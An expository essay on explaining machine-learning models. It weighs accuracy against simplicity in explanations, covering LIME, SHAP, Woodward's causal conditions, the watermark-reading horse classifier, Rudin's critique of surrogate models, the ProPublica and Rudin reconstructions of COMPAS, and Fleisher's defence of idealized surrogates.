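# Simplicity and accuracy in explanations of machine-learning models

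## What does it mean to explain a machine-learning model?

Explaining a machine-learning model means telling someone why it produces the outputs it does. The field that studies how to do this is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. An explanation can be a sentence for a refused loan applicant, a table of weights for an engineer, or a diagram of a network's internal parts for a scientist. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes an explanation, as a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question. The question often includes a contrast, as when an applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than accepting her.

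### Trained models and black boxes

A trained model is a function: it takes inputs and returns a prediction. No programmer writes the function out by hand. A computer fits it to past examples, usually by a procedure called supervised learning. Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans. Each record pairs a list of facts about a borrower, $x_i$ (income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments), with what happened, $y_i$ (the borrower repaid or did not). The computer starts from a function with arbitrary parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a loss function $L$, which measures how far each prediction lies from the recorded outcome. It then adjusts the parameters to bring down the average loss over the $n$ records in the training set:

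$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The lender holds some records back and tests the finished function $f$ on them, because a function can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

Suppose $f$ estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender grants a loan if the estimate is 0.60 or above. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.40. The lender turns her down, and she asks why.

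With a small model, the lender could show her the formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. Large models are harder to understand. ResNet, a neural network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetical operations on each image, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every parameter and follow every operation, but at one operation a second, a single image would take more than three hundred years.

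People call even a published model such as ResNet a black box, meaning that they can read all of it without understanding it. They also use the term for models whose owners keep them secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several US states use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Publishing COMPAS would end its secrecy, but a published model can still be hard to understand, as ResNet is.

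### Two kinds of accuracy, and completeness

"Accuracy" has two meanings in this field. Predictive accuracy is how well the model matches the world, for example whether the applicants whom $f$ scores low default more often. Explanatory accuracy is how well an explanation matches the model. If the lender tells an applicant that her income lowered her score, the explanation is accurate only if it did. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction but calls the second kind "descriptive accuracy". Other writers call it fidelity or faithfulness.

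An explanation of a model can be correct even when the model is wrong about the world. Suppose $f$ gives lower scores to people who change jobs often, although they repay as reliably as anyone else. "Your score is low because you have changed jobs twice" is then a correct explanation of a mistaken score. An explanation can also fit the facts about borrowers but misdescribe the model, which is easier to miss. Suppose heavy debt does lead to default, but $f$ barely uses the debt figure. "Your score is low because of your debts" is then false, even though it sounds sensible.

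Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, state formally that the thing to explain is the relation between the inputs $X$ and the model's own predictions $\hat{Y}$, whereas the model was built to capture the relation between $X$ and the true outcomes $Y$. In one respect this makes the explainer's job easier than a scientist's. A finished model normally returns the same output for the same input, nothing outside its inputs affects it, and anyone with access can easily test how it responds to different inputs. The lender can't observe what would have happened to the same borrower on a higher salary, but can rerun $f$ with £35,000 in place of £30,000 and read off the new score.

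Completeness is how much of the model an explanation covers, and it is separate from accuracy. "The model refuses everyone with more than five missed payments" may be exactly true but very incomplete, and it doesn't help an applicant who has missed two. "The model accepts people who earn over £40,000 and refuses the rest" covers every applicant, but may be wrong about one in ten of them. The literature does not always separate the two properties. Gilpin and colleagues count an explanation as more complete when it lets a person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, and they include accuracy in the definition. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) separates them, following earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues. It calls an explanation sound if it adheres to how the model works, and complete if it covers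 the whole model. A short explanation of a large model usually has to give up some accuracy or some completeness, and which one it gives up matters to the applicant.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and perhaps predictions for similar inputs, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. The applicant wants a local explanation, but a regulator deciding whether the lender may use $f$ probably wants a global one. Neither can replace the other. Missed payments might be the strongest influence on $f$ across the population without explaining why $f$ gave a low score to someone who has never missed one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reports that an explanation is called post-hoc when it interprets a system after training.

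### The main kinds of explanation

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the one being explained. The lender could run $f$ on thousands of applicants, record the scores, and train a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to predict those scores instead of the actual repayments. Gilpin and colleagues call surrogates proxy models, and see an advantage in being able to measure both how complex a surrogate is and how faithfully it follows the original.

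Feature scores divide a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from the model's average prediction and gives each input a share of the difference between that average and the prediction being explained. If the average score is 0.70, the applicant's score of 0.40 might break down into −0.18 for income, −0.10 for missed payments, −0.05 for debts and +0.03 for years in her job. The shares always add up to the difference, here −0.30. Each share is the change in the expected prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

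A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first condition that fits determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, the list predicts yes; otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, it predicts yes; otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, it predicts yes; otherwise, it predicts no. A rule list can serve as a surrogate for another model, but this one is the model itself. It is an interpretable model, simple enough to need no separate explanation. The paper's rule lists trained on these data predicted as accurately as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

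A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest such change, though Wachter and colleagues allow that a different change may be more useful to someone who cannot make the smallest one. The explanation tells the applicant what to aim for but almost nothing about how the model $f$ works.

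Accounts of internal mechanism describe how a model works inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causal parts and steps inside a neural network by studying what its units respond to and how their activity leads to the output. If the lender's $f$ were a network, such an account might identify a group of units that become active when debts are large relative to income, and trace how their activity lowers the score.

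### How LIME trades accuracy against simplicity

One widely used method writes the trade between accuracy and simplicity into a single formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME builds a surrogate for one prediction at a time, and it works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. For an input $x$, the explanation $\xi(x)$ is

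$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\operatorname{arg\,min}}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is a family of candidate explanations, such as linear formulas or decision trees, and $g$ is one member of it. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complex $g$ is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. LIME picks the $g$ with the smallest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$. Other measures of simplicity exist, and they can rank the same explanations differently.

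To compute the mismatch, LIME makes up variations on the input, runs $f$ on each, and adds up the squared errors of $g$, weighted by closeness:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,\,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each $z$ is an invented applicant, and $z'$ describes the same applicant in simplified, readable yes-or-no terms. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If $g$ is wrong by 0.1 about an invented applicant very like the real one, with weight 0.9, that adds 0.009 to the sum. An error of 0.5 about a very different applicant, with weight 0.01, adds only 0.0025. An explanation can therefore score well under LIME even if it is badly wrong about much richer applicants, as long as it is nearly right about people in the real applicant's position.

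Suppose $\Omega$ adds a penalty of 0.01 for every input that $g$ uses. A formula with two inputs and a mismatch of 0.05 then has a total of 0.07, while one with six inputs and a mismatch of 0.02 has a total of 0.08. LIME chooses the two-input formula, even though it is less accurate. If the penalty is halved to 0.005, the totals become 0.06 and 0.05, and LIME chooses the six-input formula. Neither $f$ nor the data determines the right penalty, so whoever sets up the method has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler formula. In their own experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this decision by setting a limit $K$ on the number of inputs, with no penalty up to $K$ and an infinite penalty beyond it.

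Without the penalty, if $G$ included functions as complicated as $f$, the formula would return $f$ itself, with a mismatch of zero.

### Why people want explanations

Watson and Floridi give three reasons for wanting explanations of models: to audit, to validate and to discover. They then model explanation as a game between an explainer and an inquirer.

Auditors examine models to check whether they treat people justly. A lender may leave race out of the inputs but include a postcode, which often predicts race, so an auditor needs to find out how $f$ uses it. In discovery, the aim is to learn about the world rather than the model. Watson and Floridi imagine a model that sorts patients with a poorly understood disease into groups with very different prospects. Researchers would want to know which signals it uses, since those may point to the mechanism of the disease. What they can learn depends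 on the model's predictive accuracy, because they can't draw reliable conclusions about patients from a poor model, even if it is explained faithfully.

Validation means checking that a model gets its right answers for reasons that will hold elsewhere. Watson and Floridi's example is an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses by a watermark. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), the source of the case, compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier that used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image patches. The two performed almost equally well on test images of horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher classifier. Bach and colleagues then divided each classifier's output among the pixels of the image to produce a heatmap of their contributions. The network's heatmap highlighted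 the horse, while nearly all the heat in the Fisher classifier's was on a copyright tag in the bottom left-hand corner. The photographs came from Flickr, and the horse pictures in particular often carried such a tag, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the diagnosis with what-if tests. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply reduced the Fisher classifier's support for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to cues in the questioner's posture, and so failed whenever the questioner did not know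 the answer.

In Watson and Floridi's version of the watermark story, the tag appeared on all the horse images and no others, and the classifier did perfectly in training but mislabelled every horse in the test set. That would be ordinary overfitting, which any lender would catch by holding back some records. In the original case, only about a fifth of the horse images had the tag, the test images came from the same collection, and the classifier passed. Nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade. The original case is the better argument for explanations because a properly conducted test of predictive accuracy had failed to reveal the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues report a similar case, in which a classifier told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, partly by using words such as "Posting" and "Host" that are unrelated to either.

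The popular explanation of the Fisher classifier, that it reads the watermark, is incomplete. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps for horse images, they found four strategies. Two relied on the watermark (one in upright pictures and one in wide ones), one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other riding equipment. The popular explanation leaves out the last two, but people remember it, and an engineer can learn from it not to trust the classifier outside that collection of photographs. The engineer would not have learned this from a full list of the classifier's parameters, although the list would have been more accurate and more complete. This raises the question of whether accuracy is enough to make an account of a model an explanation of it and, if not, what simplicity adds.

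## Why is a perfectly accurate copy of a model not enough to explain it?

Watson and Floridi make the main argument that accuracy is not enough. They describe an explanation of a neural network that fully satisfies a well-known philosophical account of causal explanation but is useless to the person who asked for it.

### Woodward's three conditions

According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so that someone who has it can work out what would have happened if things had been different. In 2003 Woodward proposed three conditions that every explanation must meet, and held that anything meeting all three is an explanation. Suppose that an input $X$ had the value $x$, that the output $Y$ had the value $y$, and that $M$ is the explainer's account of how $Y$ depends on $X$. Then:

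1. $M$ is true, or approximately true, and $X$ and $Y$ did have the values $x$ and $y$.
2. According to $M$, setting $X$ to $x$ makes $Y$ equal to $y$.
3. For at least one other value $x'$, $M$ correctly gives the different output $y'$ that setting $X$ to $x'$ would produce.

"Setting" a variable means changing it from outside while holding fixed everything it doesn't affect. The lender can set income in $f$ by typing in a higher figure and keeping the debts the same.

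Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that, for people with her record, $f$ refuses anyone earning under £45,000 and accepts everyone else. This explanation meets all three conditions if it is true of $f$. It correctly implies that $f$ refuses her at her actual income of £30,000 and would accept her at £45,000.

The third condition excludes facts that make no difference to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he didn't. Otherwise the condition is easy to meet. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, calls the definition "rather minimal", since one correct what-if case is enough.

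### Bob writes out the network

In Watson and Floridi's example, a neural network has correctly labelled a photograph "cat", and Alice wants to know why. Her helper, Bob, answers by writing out the network's complete formula, which has about a hundred layers of a million parameters each. He then checks his answer against Woodward's conditions. The formula is accurate, and so are the recorded input and output. The formula gives "cat" for the original photograph, and if Bob replaces the cat with a dog, both the network and the formula give "dog".

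Alice now has the network's hundred million parameters. If she uses each one in a single multiplication, and does one multiplication a second without stopping, she will need a little over three years to work through the photograph. It would actually take much longer, because networks of this kind apply the same parameters at many places in an image. At the end she will have the label "cat", which she already had at the start. To find out whether the network would still label the photograph "cat" with the animal's ears hidden, she would have to repeat the whole calculation.

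Watson and Floridi conclude that accuracy is necessary for a successful explanation but not sufficient. They argue that Bob wanted Alice to be able to predict, within some margin of error, how the network would respond to pictures similar to this one. The formula meets Woodward's conditions but does not give her that ability, so something besides those conditions must matter. They propose simplicity, by which they mean how intelligible an explanation is to Alice. They later add relevance to her decisions as a third requirement.

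A defender of Woodward could reply that the formula determines the answer to every what-if question about the network. Alice can't work out those answers, but Woodward's conditions concern only how an account relates to the thing it describes, not whether a reader can use it. If an explanation has to make somebody understand, Bob has failed to explain the label; otherwise, he has explained it in a form that Alice can't use. Watson and Floridi say they more or less take the link between explanation and understanding for granted, and they acknowledge that other philosophers dispute it.

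### Borges's map, Searle's room and Bonini's paradox

Watson and Floridi compare Bob's formula to the map in a 1946 story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's cartographers draw their territory at full scale. An ordinary map is useful because it leaves things out. A traveller can see at a glance how far apart two towns are, but on the full-scale map she would have to walk the distance. Bob's formula has the same fault, because the network is nothing more than the formula, and Alice could not take in something that large.

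Watson and Floridi follow the Borges comparison with one to John Searle's Chinese room, which suggests that more time would not solve Alice's problem. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible written replies in it by following instructions for matching symbols. If Alice lived long enough to do all the multiplications, she would likewise get the right label for any picture without knowing what about the picture mattered. Philosophers disagree about what Searle's story proves about computers, but the comparison requires only that a person can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding what its steps accomplish.

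A copy can become too complex to understand well before it is complete. Bonini's paradox, named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who simulated the workings of a firm, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. Alice would be hardly better off with one per cent of Bob's formula, which is still a million numbers. The paradox does not always hold, though. The engineer who knows that the Fisher classifier recognises horses by a watermark understands it better on learning that it also uses hurdles. Extra detail does harm only after some point, which depends on the reader and on what the detail is.

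### The complete story as the explanation

Many philosophers of science would deny that Alice's difficulties show anything about explanation. Salmon held what he called an "ontic" view, on which explanations are things or structures in the world, not descriptions of them. On this view, a virus explains a patient's fever even if the patient has never heard of viruses. Likewise, the network's own workings explain the label, and simplicity is a virtue only in how someone describes them.

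Carl Craver applies this outlook to the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells produce electrical pulses. The model includes channels in the cell's membrane that open and close, but leaves out the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. Craver therefore considers it a sketch of a mechanism and not yet a satisfactory explanation, although physiologists find it useful.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, argued that behind every explanation lies an "ideal explanatory text", a full account of how the event came about. People offer one another explanatory information, which is anything that reduces their uncertainty about what that text contains. A short answer such as "Your income was too low" can therefore be explanatory without giving the full account. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount that Salmon used both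 of Railton's ideas to argue that a purely pragmatic account, one based on what people want from explanations, has no place for objective relevance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three reasons the philosopher Elliott Sober has given for preferring the lowest level of detail. First, extra detail never spoils an explanation; at worst, it explains too much. Second, the low-level parts produce the high-level behaviour. Third, physics is complete in a way that other sciences are not, which gives an objective measure of how much an explanation covers, whereas how illuminating it is depends partly on the reader.

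All three reasons apply to Bob's formula, and some apply better than they do in nature. The multiplications alone produce the label, and since nothing outside its inputs affects a trained model, the formula leaves nothing out. In most sciences nobody could write the ideal explanatory text, but Bob has written one. Woodward's own theory seems to favour him too. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have objected to the theory, arguing that if explanations are better the more what-if questions they answer, the most detailed explanation will always be the best. No explanation of the network could answer more of these questions than its formula.

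Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defend a similar position about neural networks. In passages that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, they argue that making an explanation more complex can make it harder to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. On their view, one can explain why a network classified an image as it did by listing the weight attached to every node, the input values and the rule for choosing the most probable class.

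Páez replies that this is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always state a true account of what produced the output. One reason he gives is that many different settings of the parameters would give an equally accurate model, and nobody can verify which of them is in use. This seems mistaken, because even if the training data does not single out one setting, the finished network has one, and anyone with a copy can print it. Páez is more convincing when he proposes that the field should aim at understanding and stop arguing over the word "explanation". He cites Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who define understanding something as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it. By that test Alice does not understand the network, even if her document is called an explanation.

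Watson and Floridi come close to the same position when they answer the objection that every event has exactly one true explanation. They reply that this explanation, even if it were always available, would not usually be much use, but they don't try to refute the doctrine itself. They also allow that a complex formula might be the deepest possible explanation of an image classifier's output. This large concession weakens their argument as a claim about what an explanation is, though not as a claim about what Alice needs.

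### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Some critics have taken Craver's view to imply that adding detail always improves an explanation, but he denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out.

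Craver and David Kaplan later gave a fuller answer, which Kohár and Krickel (2020) examine in *Compare and Contrast*. On this answer, only relevant details improve an explanation, and which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. If Alice asks why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog", a parameter that affects only the score for "lorry" is irrelevant, and Bob should not have included it. Kohár and Krickel argue that the answer needs repair because it leaves unclear how to determine which details are relevant to a contrast, and because it still faces a "vertical" form of the objection. This objection is presumably that the answer gives an explainer no reason to stop adding relevant details from lower and lower levels.

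Michael Strevens agrees with Salmon and Craver that what explains an event is an objective matter, but he argues that an explanation should contain only the causal influences that made a difference to whether the event occurred. His procedure for finding them starts with a full set of premises about the causes, from which the event follows. It removes any premise that the conclusion does not need, and replaces the others with weaker ones wherever the event still follows. For example, a complete physical account of a breaking window includes influences that affected only the pattern of the cracks. The procedure removes these influences if the question is why the window broke at all.

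For the loan applicant, "income of exactly £30,000" becomes "income under £45,000", because any income in that range would have led to a refusal. Similarly, suppose Bob wrote every parameter of the network to eight decimal places, and the label would still be "cat" if he rounded them all to two. Strevens would remove the last six digits because they made no difference to the label. By this argument, Bob's formula is too long even for a reader who, unlike Alice, could take it all in.

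Strevens's procedure may not produce something Alice can use. The rounded formula still has a hundred million numbers. If most of them contributed to the label, the procedure would keep most of them, and no objective principle guarantees that the remainder will be short. Strevens also requires an explanation to group only similar causes, which rules out explaining a broken window by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom hit it. He judges similarity by fundamental physics, which helps little in deciding which settings of a network belong together.

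Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, also finds fault with the formula itself. Buijsman adapts Woodward's conditions to machine learning by requiring a general rule $M$ that matches the model, within a chosen error $\varepsilon$, for the actual input and for at least one input with a different output:

$$M(x)=f(x)\pm\varepsilon,\qquad M(x')=f(x')\pm\varepsilon,\qquad f(x)\neq f(x')$$

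Oddly, under this definition a printout of the whole network, where $M=f$, counts as an explanation but a heatmap does not, because a heatmap marks the pixels that matter without showing how the output depends on them. Even the heatmap that exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark does not qualify, although Buijsman grants that heatmaps are useful for diagnosis.

Buijsman nevertheless regards the printout as a poor explanation, for two reasons. The first is that its variables are not abstract enough. If a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet card, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". Similarly, if a classifier mistakes a picture of a yellow shovel for a banana, "because the picture is mostly yellow" is better than a list of pixel values. The two cases differ, however, because "because it was scarlet" wrongly implies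 that the pigeon would ignore a crimson card, while Bob's formula gives the right answer for every picture. The formula doesn't mention yellow, but the two sides already disagree about whether that is a defect in the explanation or only an inconvenience to the reader.

Buijsman's other reason is that the formula applies to only one model. One classifier recognises a fish called the tench by detecting human fingers, because its training photographs mostly showed anglers holding their catch. The explanation that fingers and tench went together in the training data extends to other cases, such as a hiring system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. Even a clever reader couldn't extend Bob's formula in this way. But the broader explanation accounts for how training produced such a model, while Alice asked why the finished model gave a particular output.

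### Are explanations of models causal at all?

Woodward, Salmon, Craver and Strevens all developed their views for causes in the physical world. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine-learning model is not that kind of thing. Researchers define and analyse models as mathematical functions, and they want to understand how those functions behave. A model is also software, which can run on many machines. If one machine overheats and prints "dog", it has malfunctioned, but the model has not changed. The causes at work in the chip belong only to one run on one computer.

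If this is right, it is a bigger problem for the ontic view than for Watson and Floridi. A complete causal account of Alice's label would describe electrical charges in a particular processor, and a second run would have a different account. People who ask why the network answered "cat" don't want either one. A defender of the ontic view could say that the mathematical structure explains the answer, but would then have to give up the claim that the explanation is a causal mechanism.

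Buijsman makes one small change to Woodward's conditions, replacing causation with dependence, which means that the output would have been different if the input had been different. One difficulty is that explanations run in only one direction. The height of a flagpole can be calculated from the length of its shadow, or the reverse, but only the height explains the shadow. Methods for generating counterfactual explanations of models likewise work back from a desired output to an input. Buijsman answers that a computer running the model always has to process the input before it can produce the output, so the output depends on the input and not the other way round. Bob's formula therefore still meets the conditions, and the change does not help Alice.

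### Would the formula be enough for someone with a computer?

Alice needs three years in the example because she does the arithmetic by hand. With a laptop she could finish in well under a second. Watson and Floridi can't easily object to the laptop, because they answer the complaint that their framework expects too much of Alice by saying that "Alice" may stand for a combination of people and machines, and that there is no reason to limit her to one person's abilities. But with a laptop and Bob's formula, Alice can predict the network's response to any picture she likes, which is the ability Bob wanted to give her.

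Watson and Floridi also object that the program would only give Alice new labels, as unexplained as the first one. But each new label correctly answers a what-if question, and on Woodward's account an explanation should provide such answers. The best defence of the objection is that many questions people care about cover a whole range of inputs. Alice may want to know whether any change to the background would have turned "cat" into "dog", and a single run does not settle that. Even a tiny black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible versions, or about $10^{236}$, and no computer could try them all. If someone could establish that the network ignores the background, that would answer her question at once.

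A computer could run a small enough model on every possible input. If the lender's $f$ used forty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, and a machine that scored a million of them a second would finish in under thirteen days. The lender could then answer any question about $f$ by searching the results. But it would still have to think of the question, and nobody thought to ask about the copyright tags in the horse pictures until heatmaps highlighted them.

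The copied-network argument therefore depends on the inquirer's limits, though a laptop does not remove the limits that matter. An inquirer who could survey every possible input at once, and see every pattern in the results, could learn everything about the network's behaviour from Bob's formula. Their only remaining objection would be Strevens's, that much of the formula was irrelevant to why the answer was "cat".

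## Must an explanation be accurate at all?

Watson and Floridi hold that an explanation must be accurate to succeed. But a large model may have no description that is both correct about every input and short enough for Alice to use, and a surrogate usually has to make some errors to be short. Critics say these errors make the surrogate a false account of the model. Its defenders answer that scientists routinely use falsehoods to explain things.

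### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that "explanations must be wrong," where an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates a black box. If the surrogate matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. Otherwise, it misdescribes the black box for some inputs and may mislead anyone who relies on it there. Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

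A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin argues that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the surrogate nor the model. How much this matters depends on where the errors are. Suppose a surrogate for the lender's $f$ gives the wrong decision for 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and all 1,000 earn between £40,000 and £50,000. If the lender knows this, an applicant on £30,000 can still rely on the surrogate's decision. The lender can also run both $f$ and the surrogate on any applicant to see whether they agree.

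The dilemma also applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. The statement "The model would have accepted you at £45,000" describes a single hypothetical case and can be exactly true, though incomplete. Rudin criticizes incomplete explanations on separate grounds. In her example, a heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heatmap for a transverse flute, so neither shows why the network prefers one label.

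Rudin's more serious charge is that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, race correlates with both. A surrogate that uses race could therefore imitate such a model quite well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the model never received the person's race. Changing the race and nothing else would reveal the mistake, but this test requires being able to run the model.

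### Two reconstructions of COMPAS

Outsiders can't run COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, because its owner, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Two groups used the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to try to work out whether the formula depends on race.

The first was ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. ProPublica fitted it to 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one a medium or high risk (5 or more out of 10) rather than a low one. With $p$ for that probability, the formula begins:

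$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,(\text{black}) + 1.308\,(\text{under 25}) + 0.269\,(\text{number of prior offences}) + \dots$$

The remaining terms cover other races, sex, age over 45, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant later reoffended. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend, the formula gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%. The second figure is 45% higher, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

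Northpointe's documentation describes the COMPAS score as a sum of a defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, in which only the two ages can lower the total. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reasoned from this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that, at any given age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no record whose first arrest has only just happened. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows what age alone contributes. They found that this edge was a curve, not the straight line the documentation implies. The raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

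This matters because ProPublica sorted defendants into only three age groups. An 18-year-old and a 24-year-old fall into the same group, although on the new estimate their age difference changes their raw scores by about a third of a point. Race correlates with age in these data, so a regression that can't distinguish ages within a group may attribute an effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the typical error of the most accurate model was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons across the general and violent COMPAS scores, but only by about 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

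This does not clear COMPAS, because the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. After they subtracted the effect of age from the scores, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. They suspect that COMPAS may rely on answers that reflect poverty, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. They also admit that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. However, the study shows that a surrogate without race does almost as well as one with it, so ProPublica could not infer that COMPAS uses race from the success of a surrogate that does.

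ProPublica's best-known finding still holds, because it involves no surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. These percentages compare scores with outcomes and do not show how COMPAS computes the scores. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression would be harmless under either name, as long as readers did not mistake it for a description of the COMPAS formula.

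### Falsehoods that scientists use on purpose

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood meant to help, such as the frictionless planes that physics students use to learn about motion. Philosophers' favourite example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount of gas $n$ through a constant $R$. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure within about half a per cent of the more realistic van der Waals equation. In a half-litre container, the law's pressure is about 25% higher than that equation's. Physicists know when the error becomes large, so they can use the law where the error is small.

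The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods", and requires only that an idealized model be true enough for its purpose. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* goes further, arguing that an idealization can help because it is false. The world contains many overlapping patterns, and an accurate description of all of them would hide the one an inquirer wants to understand. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by showing that bats who return favours do better in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions make the pattern visible by leaving out the effects of real heredity and chance, which would blur it.

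Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this literature to defend surrogates. He first states the case against them, which he calls the rationalization objection, as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the model.
2. A surrogate is not perfectly faithful to the model's outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.

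It follows that surrogates probably do not give a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts premises 1 and 2, as Rudin's dilemma requires, and rejects premise 3. The ideal gas law misdescribes how molecules behave and predicts some pressures incorrectly, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

To extend this to machine learning, Fleisher has to show that surrogates resemble idealized scientific models and are not merely mistaken. His example is LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's outputs near one input. He argues that LIME's falsehoods serve three purposes that idealizations serve in science. First, they simplify the explanation to a short linear formula that a person could work out with pen and paper. Second, they mark what makes no important difference. The ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a picture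 that hardly affect the label. Third, they direct attention to the pattern that the inquirer cares about. For a loan application, LIME covers only small changes, which are usually the ones an applicant can make.

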